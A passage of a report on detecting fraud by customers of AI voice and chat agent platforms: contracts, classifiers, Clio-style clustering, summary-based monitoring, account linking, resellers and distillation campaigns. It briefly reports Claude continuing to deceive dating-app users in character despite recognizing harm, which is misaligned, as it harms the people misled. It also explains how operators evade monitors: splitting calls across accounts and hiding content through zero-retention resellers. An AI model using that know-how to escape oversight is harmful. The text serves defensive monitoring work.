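where g is what the customer gains by breaking it, q is the chance that the platform or a court enforces it, L is the loss the contract imposes, and A is the amount the customer has within reach. The customer cannot lose more than it has, so the smaller of L and A counts.

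A contractual penalty does little to deter a customer with few assets to lose. Suppose a clinic that can pay a $200,000 claim would save $5,000 by calling people without their consent. If the chance of facing the claim is 10%, its expected loss is $20,000, so it does better to keep its contractual promise to get consent. A front company might have only $300 in prepaid credit to lose. The 1,797 fraudulent calls in the earlier worked example earned $1,438, so the company would come out ahead even if it were certain to lose the $300. Raising the penalty from $200,000 to $2 million would not change this, because the company could not pay either amount.

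If a technical limit capped the front company at 50 calls, the company would earn only $40, and a 14% chance of losing its credit would be enough to make the fraud unprofitable. Under ElevenLabs' terms, customers already lose unused credits when their accounts close, so ElevenLabs would not have to sue. Contracts and technical limits therefore work better together than either does alone, at least when the fraudster's own money is at stake.

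Concern for reputation strengthens a contract's effect on lawful businesses. A clinic that loses its phone service has to explain why to patients, and perhaps to a licensing board, while the owner of a front company can abandon the name. Many customers fall between the two. An aggressive telemarketer may have an office and staff but move its profits elsewhere before anyone can claim them. How seriously it takes the contract will depend on how strictly the platform has enforced it in the past.

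### What a platform gains from having the contract

Contract terms can be useful even if they do little to deter fraudsters. A platform that cuts off a paying customer can be sued, and clear terms let it act on a reasonable suspicion instead of waiting for proof. A right to request records also lets the platform treat a failure to respond as evidence. If a customer has agreed to produce proof of consent and ignores a request for it, the platform can suspend the customer without first proving that any particular call was illegal.

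Written terms also make it harder for an operator to claim ignorance. In the New Hampshire civil case, the judge tripled the damages because Kramer had acted knowingly. A signed promise to obtain consent, together with a guide to what the law requires, could help show that an operator knowingly broke the rules. If someone gave a false name at sign-up, the platform can also use that false statement in court.

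But the terms leave platforms free to do very little with these powers. ElevenLabs' safety page says that staff and software "actively monitor our platform", while its terms "expressly disclaim any duty or obligation" to monitor content. The two statements are compatible, because a company may do more than its contract requires. But the disclaimer would make it hard for a customer to sue ElevenLabs under the contract for failing to monitor. A contract with the customer cannot remove duties that the law imposes on the platform.

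#### Microsoft's suit over stolen access

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, alleging that they had used stolen API keys, the codes that identify paying customers' software, to get into its Azure OpenAI service and sell access to others. According to the security news site CyberScoop, buyers used the accounts to make thousands of images that broke Microsoft's and OpenAI's rules. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) stated that the company's terms of use prohibited this conduct, and that the group had to deliberately get around its safeguards.

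Microsoft's terms helped show which uses it had authorized, but the suit did not depend on the thieves having agreed to them. Microsoft relied on federal laws against computer intrusion, racketeering and bypassing copyright protections, among others, and Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists the suit as a trademark case. This matters for agent platforms because a person using a stolen account is usually not the customer who signed the contract.

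About three weeks after Microsoft filed the suit, Law360 reported that a judge had authorized the company to seize a website central to the scheme. Some suspected members of the group then emailed Microsoft to blame one another, according to The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme*. Others in the group's channels published personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. In February 2025 Microsoft amended its complaint to name four people, whom Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* places in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

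The court could therefore act against the website before Microsoft had publicly named anyone. Collecting damages from people in Iran or Vietnam would be much harder. A court can even rule against people who never appear. In an earlier case that did not involve AI, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order* (2021) granted Microsoft a permanent injunction against two unnamed defendants who never appeared. Such an order is most useful when the fraud depends on a domain or server that somebody else can hand over.

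Few voice platforms could easily do what Microsoft did, because Microsoft has a Digital Crimes Unit that investigates and brings such cases. Even its three weeks would be slow against a phone scam. Telnyx, by comparison, blocked the fake FCC callers within 17 hours. A lawsuit is better suited to a group that keeps returning than to a single fraudulent account.

### Whether the people called get any protection

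The person who answers the phone is not a party to any of these contracts. An indemnity compensates the platform, and a broken promise about consent normally gives a claim to the platform rather than to the person called. The terms help that person only if they make the operator more careful or lead the platform to stop the calls.

Making customers legally responsible for an agent's calls can do little to ensure that the calls are lawful. The phone feature of xAI's Grok Bot is an example. The agent uses temporary phone numbers to call businesses for paying subscribers, negotiating bills and booking appointments. According to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026), the terms make subscribers legally responsible for the calls, including compliance with recording and robocall laws. Many subscribers will not know which state's recording law applies when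 their agent phones a company across the country.

A receptionist who objects to a Grok Bot call sees only a temporary number and may need xAI's help to find the subscriber responsible. The product's other features may do more to limit misuse. A subscription leaves a payment record, and live transcripts let an honest subscriber notice a mistake. Long calls also use up a weekly allowance, which makes mass calling more expensive, though xAI may have introduced the allowance to control its own costs.

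Insurance could help some victims by providing money an operator lacks. ElevenLabs announced a policy covering the actions of its voice agents, tied to a certification called AIUC-1. TechDefused reported that ElevenLabs obtained the certification after more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, including cases in which an agent invents facts or follows instructions an attacker slipped into a conversation. ElevenLabs said the results allowed insurers to cover what its customers' agents do.

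These tests address the problem of an honest operator whose agent misbehaves. In a scam, the agent does what its operator wants, so a reliable agent may even make the scam more effective. Liability insurance also commonly excludes harm that the insured person caused deliberately. The policy might help a patient who lost money because a real clinic's agent gave false information, if its terms cover that loss, but it probably would not help someone who lost savings to a fake bank.

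Insurers could still protect people indirectly by charging more to cover platforms with weak customer checks, or by refusing to cover them. TechDefused's account lists safety, security and accountability among the tests' subjects but does not mention screening the businesses that rent the agents. Until the price or availability of insurance depends on that screening, the policy gives ElevenLabs a reason to make its agents dependable but much less reason to find out who is using them.

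## Monitoring what customers' agents say and do

A platform can learn whether customers are complying with their contracts only by looking at what their agents do. It first records data from each call, and software scores the data for signs of fraud. The platform then groups the scores by account, because several odd calls from one customer are stronger evidence than the same number spread across many customers. One transcript in which a dental practice's agent asks for a banking password might contain a speech-recognition error, but such errors wouldn't explain 40 of these transcripts from the same account. Staff review the most suspicious accounts and decide whether to warn the customer, limit its calls or ban it.

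### Signals in content and behavior

Content signals come from what the operator tells the agent to do, what the agent says, and which tools it uses, such as a web browser or a payment page. Behavioral signals come from the pattern of calls, which a platform can see without knowing what anyone said. The table gives an example of each.

| Signal | Pattern worth a closer look | Possible innocent reason | Available if the platform stores no conversations? |
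|---|---|---|---|
| Content: instructions | The agent must say it works for a bank | The operator is that bank | Usually, because the platform needs them to run the agent |
| Content: transcripts | Requests for security codes or urgent payment | A company is confirming a customer's identity | Only if software checks calls live |
| Content: tool use | The agent logs in to many people's accounts | Those people hired the operator to manage them | Partly, if a log shows which tools ran |
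| Behavior: call volume | A sudden jump | A seasonal campaign | Yes |
| Behavior: call length | Most people hang up within seconds | The calls are short reminders | Yes |
| Behavior: spread of numbers | Thousands of people with no link to the business | A new company is looking for customers | Yes |
| Behavior: complaints | Several from unrelated people | A very large lawful campaign | Yes |

Behavioral signals are easy to collect but are weak evidence of a customer's purpose. A clinic's flu campaign and a tax scam can both produce thousands of short calls in an afternoon. Content is stronger evidence, but often still not enough. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), a meaningful share of threat activity involves gray-zone requests, such as translating a text or creating a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context.

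Javadi, Cloete and colleagues proposed watching for such signals before today's voice agents existed. Their 2020 paper, *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'*, dealt with companies that rented out tools such as facial recognition and synthetic speech. These companies charged for each request, so they already had to count requests and know who sent them. The researchers suggested starting with billing records and adding inputs, outputs and data derived from them where necessary.

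Javadi and colleagues described two ways to find misuse. A company can write a specific indicator for each abuse it foresees. For example, a customer that searches for the same face in many unrelated images may be tracking someone. To find abuses it has not foreseen, the company can compare a customer's activity with its own past activity and with that of other customers. Javadi and colleagues did not test their indicators on real customers, and said that a match would often only suggest misuse. Their comparison between customers also assumes that most customers behave properly, which may not be true of a small platform that has become popular with aggressive telemarketers.

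### Why most alarms are false

Many monitoring systems use a classifier that scores each conversation and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. As with warning signs at sign-up, most alarms are false when fraud is rare, even if the classifier is very good. If 0.1% of a million calls are fraudulent, a detector that catches 95% of the fraudulent calls and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones will raise 950 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones.

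| | Fraudulent calls | Lawful calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| No alarm | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms, or 8.7%, are right. If a reviewer needed three minutes for each alarm, checking them all would take 547 hours. In general, the share of alarms that are right is

rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

where b is the share of calls that are fraudulent, r is the share of fraudulent calls the detector catches, and f is the share of lawful calls it wrongly flags.

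The formula shows that reducing false positives would help most. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the share of alarms that are right to 49%. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 99% would barely change that share, bringing it to only 9.0%.

The share of alarms that are right also depends heavily on how common fraud is. If 1% of calls were fraudulent, about 49% of the original detector's alarms would be right. A platform can therefore use its reviewers better by focusing on groups where fraud is more common, which may include newly opened accounts.

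### Pooling calls by account

A platform can count alarms by account instead of treating each one separately. Suppose the million calls come from 10,000 accounts that make 100 calls each, and that ten of them are fraudulent and make all 1,000 fraudulent calls. A fraudulent account would raise about 95 alarms, while an honest one would raise about one.

If staff reviewed only accounts with at least ten alarms, they would almost certainly see all ten fraudulent accounts. The chance of seeing even one honest account would be less than one in 1,000, provided that the detector's errors were independent. Reviewers would read ten files instead of 10,940 alarms. The delay would be short, because a fraudulent account would reach ten alarms after about 11 calls. A threshold of five alarms would flag fraudulent accounts sooner, but would add about 34 honest accounts to the review.

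Pooling, like a cap on calls, does not help against a fraudster who needs only one call. It is also less effective when a fraudster spreads calls over many accounts, unless the platform can link those accounts to one person.

#### When the same error repeats

The calculation above assumes that false alarms fall on honest accounts at random, but in practice they tend to fall on the same kinds of business. A detector may flag lawful debt collectors, for example, because they, like scammers, phone people who don't expect the call, ask them to confirm who they are, and press them to pay.

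Suppose 20 of the honest accounts belong to debt collectors, and the detector wrongly flags 40% of their calls. Each account would raise about 40 alarms and pass the ten-alarm threshold. The detector's overall false-positive rate could still be 1%, because these accounts would produce only 800 of the 9,990 false alarms. But staff would review 30 accounts, and only ten of them would be fraudulent.

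Collecting more calls would not correct this error. With the detector above, one alarm multiplies the odds of fraud by 0.95/0.01, or 95. The odds start at 1 to 999, so one alarm raises them to about 1 to 10. A second independent alarm would raise them to about 9 to 1. If the second alarm would repeat any mistake behind the first, the odds stay at about 1 to 10, however high the software's combined score is. A debt collector with 400 alarms in 1,000 calls is no more likely to be a fraudster than one with 40 in 100.

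The platform needs different evidence to settle the question. It can check the collector's license where the state requires one, ask the creditor whether it hired the collector, or find out whose bank account receives the money. It can also compare the collector with other collectors instead of with dentists. Once staff have cleared the business, the platform should record why, so that they don't have to review the account every week because of the same alarms. It should still watch for other changes, because a thief could later take over the account.

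### Clio and patterns across many accounts

A classifier finds only the kinds of harm it has learned to recognize. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described a system that Anthropic built to find patterns that nobody had specified in advance. It works in several steps:

1. A language model summarizes one feature of each conversation, such as the task the user asked for.
2. Another model turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers.
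3. A standard clustering method, k-means, groups the conversations whose numbers lie close together.
4. A language model reads examples from each group and writes a title and description.
5. The system arranges thousands of small groups under broader headings, which an analyst can browse on a map or as a tree.

The team tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing, though real conversations may be messier. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each, so an agent platform could afford to analyze every call if its transcripts were of similar length.

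The main version of Clio protects privacy by leaving out personal details and discarding groups that contain too few accounts or conversations. For safety work, Anthropic drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorized staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

In one case, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together to abuse the service, and removed them. Another group of accounts used the same complicated instructions to obtain sexually explicit role-play. Tamkin and colleagues noted that Clio, which groups conversations by meaning, caught several of these attempts that a search for matching text would have missed.

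An agent platform could use the same method to compare operators. If 15 supposedly unrelated businesses had agents that warned people about a suspicious payment and then asked for a security code, the similarity would justify a closer look. But the businesses might simply have copied a template from the platform's website, which is one reason Anthropic said it did not automatically ban accounts based on Clio's groups.

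#### What Clio revealed about classifiers

The researchers also used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. A language model rated conversations for concerning behavior from one to five, and the researchers compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

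The groups where the measures disagreed revealed repeated errors like the one about debt collectors. The classifiers often flagged requests for résumé help, perhaps because résumés contain so much personal information. They also flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. But they flagged only 31% of conversations in a group devoted to unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, and they often missed sexually explicit material when a user asked for a translation.

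None of these errors involved phone fraud, but similar ones could occur on a voice platform. For example, a clinic's reminder calls contain names and birth dates, as a résumé does. A platform should test its detector in every language its agents speak. The researchers treated the language model's ratings as correct, so their method would have missed any mistakes that the model and the classifiers shared.

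Clio may also miss a single serious case, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. It analyzes only the conversations themselves, so it can't detect what happens afterwards, such as whether a caller's victim sends money.

### Summaries of an agent's activity

Clio gives analysts a broad view of many users. Anthropic built a second system to examine individual users after it released computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate software on a screen. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user might be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers by faking interest in their ads, and a single click isn't enough to tell which.

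A language model first summarizes each interaction. It reads everything the user sent and everything Claude did, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), and reduces it to a few hundred. The summary describes the user's apparent intent and any real-world effects. Anthropic keeps the exact instructions secret to make the summarizer harder to attack.

A model can then read hundreds of these short summaries, usually all from one user, and write a report on the overall pattern. In the report, the model breaks the activity down by type, analyzes possible harms, assigns a harm level, and cites interactions that support its conclusions. Staff read the report first. If they agree that it suggests a violation, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others, and may then warn or ban the user. Without the random sample, they would see mainly evidence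 that supports the report's conclusions.

Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether harm had occurred. At a 4% error rate, an account with 500 calls could have about 20 misleading summaries, so reviewers need access to the originals.

The staff also compared the system's harm ratings for whole accounts with human judgments. They measured precision, the share of flagged accounts that were truly harmful, and recall, the share of harmful accounts the system flagged. In their February 2025 publication, Sumers and colleagues did not report either figure, and an outsider would need both to estimate how many honest customers the system flags.

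The summarizer found harms that were not on its list, including attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst behavior it found in real use was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

Summaries would suit voice agents well because a phone call already produces a transcript. However, this kind of review happens after the call. To stop a scam call in progress, a platform needs a faster check while the agent is speaking, even a less accurate one. The platform can then use the slower review to decide what to do about the account.

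### From suspicion to a warning, limit or ban

The strength of evidence a platform needs depends on what it plans to do. An action is worthwhile when

pH > (1 − p)C

where p is the probability that the account is fraudulent, H is the harm the action would prevent if it is, and C is the cost to the customer if it is honest.

Suppose a one-hour pause would prevent $500 of losses to a scam or cost an honest business $50. The pause is worthwhile if the probability of fraud is above 9%, which is close to the probability after a single alarm in the earlier example. A ban might prevent another $5,000 of losses but cost an honest business $20,000, so the platform should be at least 80% sure of fraud before imposing one. It can therefore let software pause accounts briefly and leave bans to people.

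A warning suits a careless business, which can correct a missing disclosure or a faulty contact list, but it would only tell a fraudster that they are being monitored. A limit on calls is useful when staff aren't sure which kind of customer they have, because the customer can keep making a few calls while staff investigate. Anthropic also uses graduated responses. It generally does not remove an account for one piece of sexually explicit content, but it did remove the group of accounts that Clio found, because they were acting together.

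### What recent misuse reports show

AI companies now regularly publish reports on customers they have banned. The reports describe selected cases, so they show what companies can find but not how much they miss.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a fraud that closely resembles the misuse of a voice agent, except that the conversations were in text. A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised the people on them as human, but Claude played most of them. During two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas that had talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. Users paid to keep chatting. The studio also hired real people for video calls, which made the apps more convincing.

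The instructions told the personas never to reveal that they were automated, but otherwise looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. Anthropic concluded that none of the exchanges showed the deception or how the studio made money. A companion app can lawfully use a character that stays in role if its users know they are talking to software. To tell the difference, a reviewer would have had to look at how the studio advertised its apps.

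In a few sampled conversations, Claude recognized in its reasoning that the conversation was harmful, for example when a user mentioned a serious illness, but still replied in character. A platform could use such reasoning as another signal, although it would appear too rarely to rely on.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to run investment, romance and gambling scams and to impersonate the police. The first lead came from WhatsApp. The network may have contacted hundreds of people.

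OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers two further scams from February. In one, which OpenAI named "Date Bait", a group used ChatGPT accounts alongside an API customer's chatbot that posed as a receptionist for a dating service. The group asked ChatGPT to write daily reports listing how much it hoped to take from each victim. Some users gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice. Another group, "False Witness", posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to earlier scams.

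Google's recent reports deal mainly with hacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes malicious Android software called PROMPTSPY, which the security company ESET found first. The software sent a description of the victim's screen to Google's Gemini model, which returned instructions for where to tap or swipe.

| Case | Known scale | What first led to it | Evidence of delay |
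|---|---|---|---|
| Dating apps (Anthropic) | At least 25,000 people in two weeks | Not stated | Already operating more than 20 apps |
| Cambodian scam network (OpenAI) | Possibly hundreds of targets | A lead from WhatsApp | Start date not stated |
| "Date Bait" (OpenAI) | Probably hundreds of victims a month | Not stated | Already taking money from victims |
| "False Witness" (OpenAI) | At least six fake law firms | Not stated | FBI alert in August 2025, six months before OpenAI's report |
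| PROMPTSPY (Google) | Not stated | Discovery by ESET | Start date not stated |

None of these reports gives both the date the misuse began and the date the company stopped it, so outsiders cannot calculate the delay. OpenAI may have banned the accounts long before it published its report, so the FBI's alert does not show that OpenAI was six months late. But several of the operations were well established when the companies described them. Companies could make their reports much more useful by stating how long each banned account had been active and how many people it had contacted.

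The WhatsApp lead shows why a company may need outside help. WhatsApp could see messages reaching targets, while OpenAI could see scammers drafting and translating them. Google's *Our latest fraud and scams advisory* describes scams that are similarly split across services. Scammers open Google accounts in bulk under names that resemble police forces, send invitations through messaging apps, and then pressure victims in voice or video calls.

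Internal detection still finds many accounts that break the rules. Anthropic banned 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyberattacks. It identified the accounts using both automated safeguards and its own investigators.

### Guardrails that operators set themselves

Agent platforms often give operators tools for controlling their own agents. A clinic might block its agent from giving medical advice, or have it transfer the call to a nurse if a patient sounds distressed. These guardrails protect a well-meaning operator from its agent's mistakes. The operator chooses them, receives the alerts, and can usually change them.

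Monitoring the operator has a different purpose, so the platform has to decide what to look for and prevent the operator from turning the monitoring off. A fraudulent operator has no reason to set a guardrail against fraud, and may use the same controls to make its scam work better. The dating-app studio told its personas to deflect requests for video calls, and in effect monitored its victims, using software to track which users had begun to suspect that they were talking to a bot.

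A platform should therefore be careful about presenting guardrails as protection against bad customers. Guardrails can still help with monitoring if the platform makes some of them compulsory, as HighLevel does with its limits on when its agents may call, and treats changes to the optional ones as a possible warning sign. For example, an operator may have a good reason for removing the sentence in which its agent identifies itself as AI, but a reviewer should ask why.

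### Zero retention and confidentiality

Most of these methods need a record of what customers' agents said, and some customers pay to have no record kept. Anthropic excludes certain accounts from its Clio safety investigations, including trusted organizations with zero-retention agreements. This is reasonable if the organization is well known and controls who uses its account, but less so if it resells access or builds a product for others.

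Anthropic encountered this problem in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated and found a platform serving dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform used a zero-retention service to hide the content of their requests. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the platform's users continued to reach Anthropic's models through partners with zero-retention arrangements. Anthropic now considers some data retention necessary to identify misuse in sensitive biology.

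As a compromise between storing every call and storing none, a voice platform could use software to score each call live, then delete the audio and transcript and keep only the score, the length of the call and the reason for any alarm. The platform could still pool alarms by account, but a reviewer could not check whether a particular alarm was right. To allow that check, the platform might keep for a week any call that raised an alarm, if the customer had agreed in advance. At the false-positive rate in the earlier example, it would keep about 1% of lawful calls.

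Platforms that monitor calls may also need consent from the people their customers' agents talk to. US federal law allows recording if one party to the call consents, but about a dozen states require everyone's consent. A platform can require agents to announce the recording at the start of the call. Some state laws also cover listening in, so a platform that analyzes calls live without storing them may still need consent.

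In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation poses a harder problem, because it gives extra protection to sensitive data such as health information. Javadi and colleagues argued that a company that monitored such data would probably need explicit consent from the people concerned. But the company often could not identify those people, or tell whether the data was sensitive, without first examining it. They suggested that a law requiring companies to monitor could solve this by providing a different legal basis. They also expected that some companies might prefer to "play dumb", since knowledge of wrongdoing can create legal duties.

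Summaries reduce how many people need to read private conversations, but they don't make the information anonymous. A summary of a law firm's calls could reveal a client's plans without naming anyone. Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in Clio's final output when they audited an analysis of 5,000 conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) later examined how private information can be extracted from such summaries despite the layers of protection. Anthropic applies the same access rules to its summaries of individual users as to the original conversations, which is a sensible minimum for any platform.

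### Appeals by customers banned in error

An honest business that loses its account needs to know what it did wrong. A debt collector told only that it broke the platform's usage policy cannot know whether to send its license or its consent records. But if the platform explains exactly which signals it detected, it also teaches fraudsters what to avoid. A workable compromise is to name the type of problem and give the dates of one or two of the calls, which an honest operator can look up in its own records.

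The platform holds no transcript that could clear a customer with zero retention, so such customers would be wise to keep their own recordings where the law allows. The platform should treat those recordings with some caution, since a fraudster could leave out incriminating calls or invent harmless ones, but it can compare them with its own records of each call's time and length.

Someone other than the original reviewer should decide the appeal, and should examine the calls before seeing the software's score. Otherwise, the reviewer may repeat the detector's mistake about debt collectors. The platform could restore a small daily allowance while it decides, unless there is strong evidence that people are losing money.

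The platform can also use successful appeals to improve the detector. If half of all overturned bans involve debt collectors, the platform has found an error it can correct. However, the number of successful appeals does not measure how many bans were wrong, because some honest customers will move to a competitor without appealing.

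## Linked accounts, resold access and stolen keys

Pooling alarms by account works only if each customer has one account and controls it. A fraudster may run dozens of accounts and make a few calls from each. Another may buy access from a reseller, whose account mixes the fraudulent calls with those of honest clients. A thief who uses an honest customer's API key will appear in the records as that customer, with its clean history.

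Suppose a fraudster makes five calls from each of 36 accounts. No account can raise more than five alarms, so none reaches the ten-alarm threshold for review in the earlier example. If the platform knew that one person controlled all 36, it would see about 171 alarms from 180 calls, compared with about two from the same number of calls by honest customers.

### How platforms link accounts

To find such groups, a platform looks for features that accounts share. The payment company Stripe compares new sign-ups with past abuse across its network, using signals such as device fingerprints (technical details that help to recognize a particular device), network addresses and email domains, according to Bakouch's *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business*. A platform can add its own records of when accounts are active and what they ask for.

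| Shared feature | What it may suggest | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment details | One person pays for all the accounts | A parent company pays for its branches |
| Device | One person signs in to all of them | An employee manages several clients' accounts |
| Network address | The users are in the same place | Unrelated firms share an office building |
| Timing | One program runs the accounts | Clinics start calling when they open |
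| Similar requests | The accounts use the same script | Operators copied the platform's template |

One shared feature is weak evidence that two accounts are linked, because a platform compares so many accounts. Ten thousand accounts form about 50 million pairs. If one in 1,000 unrelated pairs shares some feature by chance, the platform will find about 50,000 false matches. Requiring a second, equally rare feature would cut these to about 50, but only if the two features were independent. People in one office may share a network address, a computer and a company card, so software that treats these as separate pieces of evidence counts the same connection three times.

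A marketing agency that runs voice agents for 30 dental practices could match every row of the table. The platform can avoid most of this confusion by letting the agency register the accounts as a group and name the practice behind each one. Staff then don't need to investigate links they already know about, and an undeclared link becomes more informative.

Platforms should take particular care with chains of links. If one of those practices shares a building's network with a fraudulent company, software that follows every link could put that company, the agency and all 30 practices into one group. The platform can reasonably review the whole group, but it should have direct evidence against each account before banning it.

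#### When only the requests are left

Sometimes a platform can learn nothing from payment details, devices and addresses, and has only the requests to examine. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested how much a provider can learn from requests by inserting groups of 50 accounts into real chatbot traffic. The accounts sent questions chosen for copying a model's skills. Detectors that examined one account at a time caught almost nothing. Detectors that looked for groups of accounts with related requests caught the simplest campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with a false-alarm rate of about 2%.

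However, honest accounts running a standard test of a model's abilities set off one of the main detectors about as often as the copying campaigns did. The software could detect coordination but not its purpose. The 50 accounts also made up at least 14% of the accounts in each test, and Khilar found no usable detector when the share was 2.5% or less. A fraud ring could easily make up a smaller share of the accounts on a large platform.

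Similar requests were much more useful when combined with other links. When the detector started with 30% of a campaign's accounts, it found between 96% and 100% of all the campaign's accounts, although having the campaign's size gave it an advantage. A platform that finds a few accounts through a shared payment card could use the same approach to look for the rest.

### The campaigns to copy Claude

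Some of the largest known networks of fraudulent accounts were allegedly used for distillation rather than phone fraud. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. On average, each account had only about 700 exchanges.

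Anthropic traced the campaigns mainly through IP addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure behind them. Other companies had seen some of the same groups on their own services. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times. Metadata in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff, and the timing of MiniMax's campaign matched its public product plans. Many of the prompts looked harmless alone, but variations of them arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

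Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies bought it from proxy services, which resell access through large pools of accounts. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the requests used for copying with requests from unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned one account, a new one replaced it.

In response, Anthropic built classifiers to detect distillation and tools to detect coordinated accounts. It began sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups, which people most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. Anthropic gave no figures for how much copying these changes prevented.

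In September 2026, three US agencies, including the FBI, issued an advisory about copying campaigns and named six Chinese companies in it, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Khilar cites two other cases that Anthropic reported that month. One campaign made more than 151 million exchanges through about 3,500 accounts, which Anthropic linked because they all used the same fixed prompt. In the other, a relay used 5,380 accounts to forward almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days, or about six requests per account per day. Khilar considers relays the hardest case, because their accounts carry real people's requests and may look just like ordinary ones.

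A phone-fraud ring would leave some of the same traces as a copying campaign, since it also has to pay, sign in and reuse a script that works. But copying a model takes a huge number of answers, while 1,800 calls can be enough for a profitable scam, so a voice platform would have much less data in which to find a pattern. However, it has evidence that Anthropic lacked. People who receive scam calls may complain, and agents on apparently unrelated accounts may all tell victims to send money to the same place.

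### Free credits and repeat sign-ups

AI companies often give new customers free credit, which makes a fraudulent account worth having even if its owner never calls anyone. Okta, which sells identity software, studied sellers of discounted model access in 2026 and found discounts of 70% to 90% on subscription prices. One seller said it pooled accounts holding free cloud credits and charged its customers 5% to 15% of the official price. It had accidentally exposed its user count of 881, of whom 872 were active. Another seller, which said it relied on credits for start-ups, had fewer than 1,000 users. Okta said its examples were a fraction of the market and believes that the Chinese-language part is much larger.

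At the first seller's prices, an account with $100 of free credit brings in $5 to $15. A check that adds more than $15 to the cost of each account would remove the profit, and so would a much smaller credit. Start-up grants are a far more attractive target, because Anthropic's grants range from $25,000 to $100,000 and even the smallest would bring in $1,250 to $3,750 at the same prices. Companies should examine applicants for large grants much more closely than people who want a small trial.

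Stripe's estimates of repeat sign-ups at AI companies vary. A Stripe interview in Every's *How Stripe Is Building for an Agent Native World* put them at about 7% of sign-ups. Stripe's *How AI changes the fight against fraud* reported that 14% of new accounts were suspect, and Bakouch later linked more than one in six sign-ups to the practice. Abuse may have grown, but Stripe may also have improved its detection or widened its definition. In the most extreme case, a user opened more than 86,000 accounts at an AI company and never made a legitimate payment. Over two months, ElevenLabs blocked 2,000 users a day from abusing its free tier.

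Okta and Stripe both sell defenses against this kind of abuse, so they have a commercial reason to emphasize it. Stripe says it detects 155,000 fraudulent free trials a day and that 95% of its detections are correct. If that rate applies to all 155,000, Stripe wrongly flags about 7,750 honest customers' trials each day.

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, used to offer free trials without asking for a payment card. The trials cost it nearly as much as serving some groups of paying customers, or even more. Cursor began to require a card, lost fewer customers than it had feared, and later replaced the trial with a very limited free plan. A card requirement is still only a weak identity check, and Stripe warns companies not to block all virtual cards, because honest customers use them for privacy and security.

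Free credit calls for more caution on a voice platform than on a coding tool. Abuse of a coding trial mostly costs the company money, but someone who abuses a calling trial can also defraud the people they call.

### Customers behind a reseller

A relay checks its own customer, picks one of the accounts it controls and forwards the request to the model developer, which sees only the relay's account. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers that worked this way. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17. Yet many buyers were honest, since the services appeared in 187 academic papers, mostly by researchers in places such as China where official access is restricted. A developer that shuts down a relay will probably cut off some honest buyers along with any criminals.

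Criminals use API resellers. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks carried out with AI, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026). The agency said attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or access from "illegal API resellers". It was warning about hacking, not phone fraud, and did not estimate how many attackers bought resold access.

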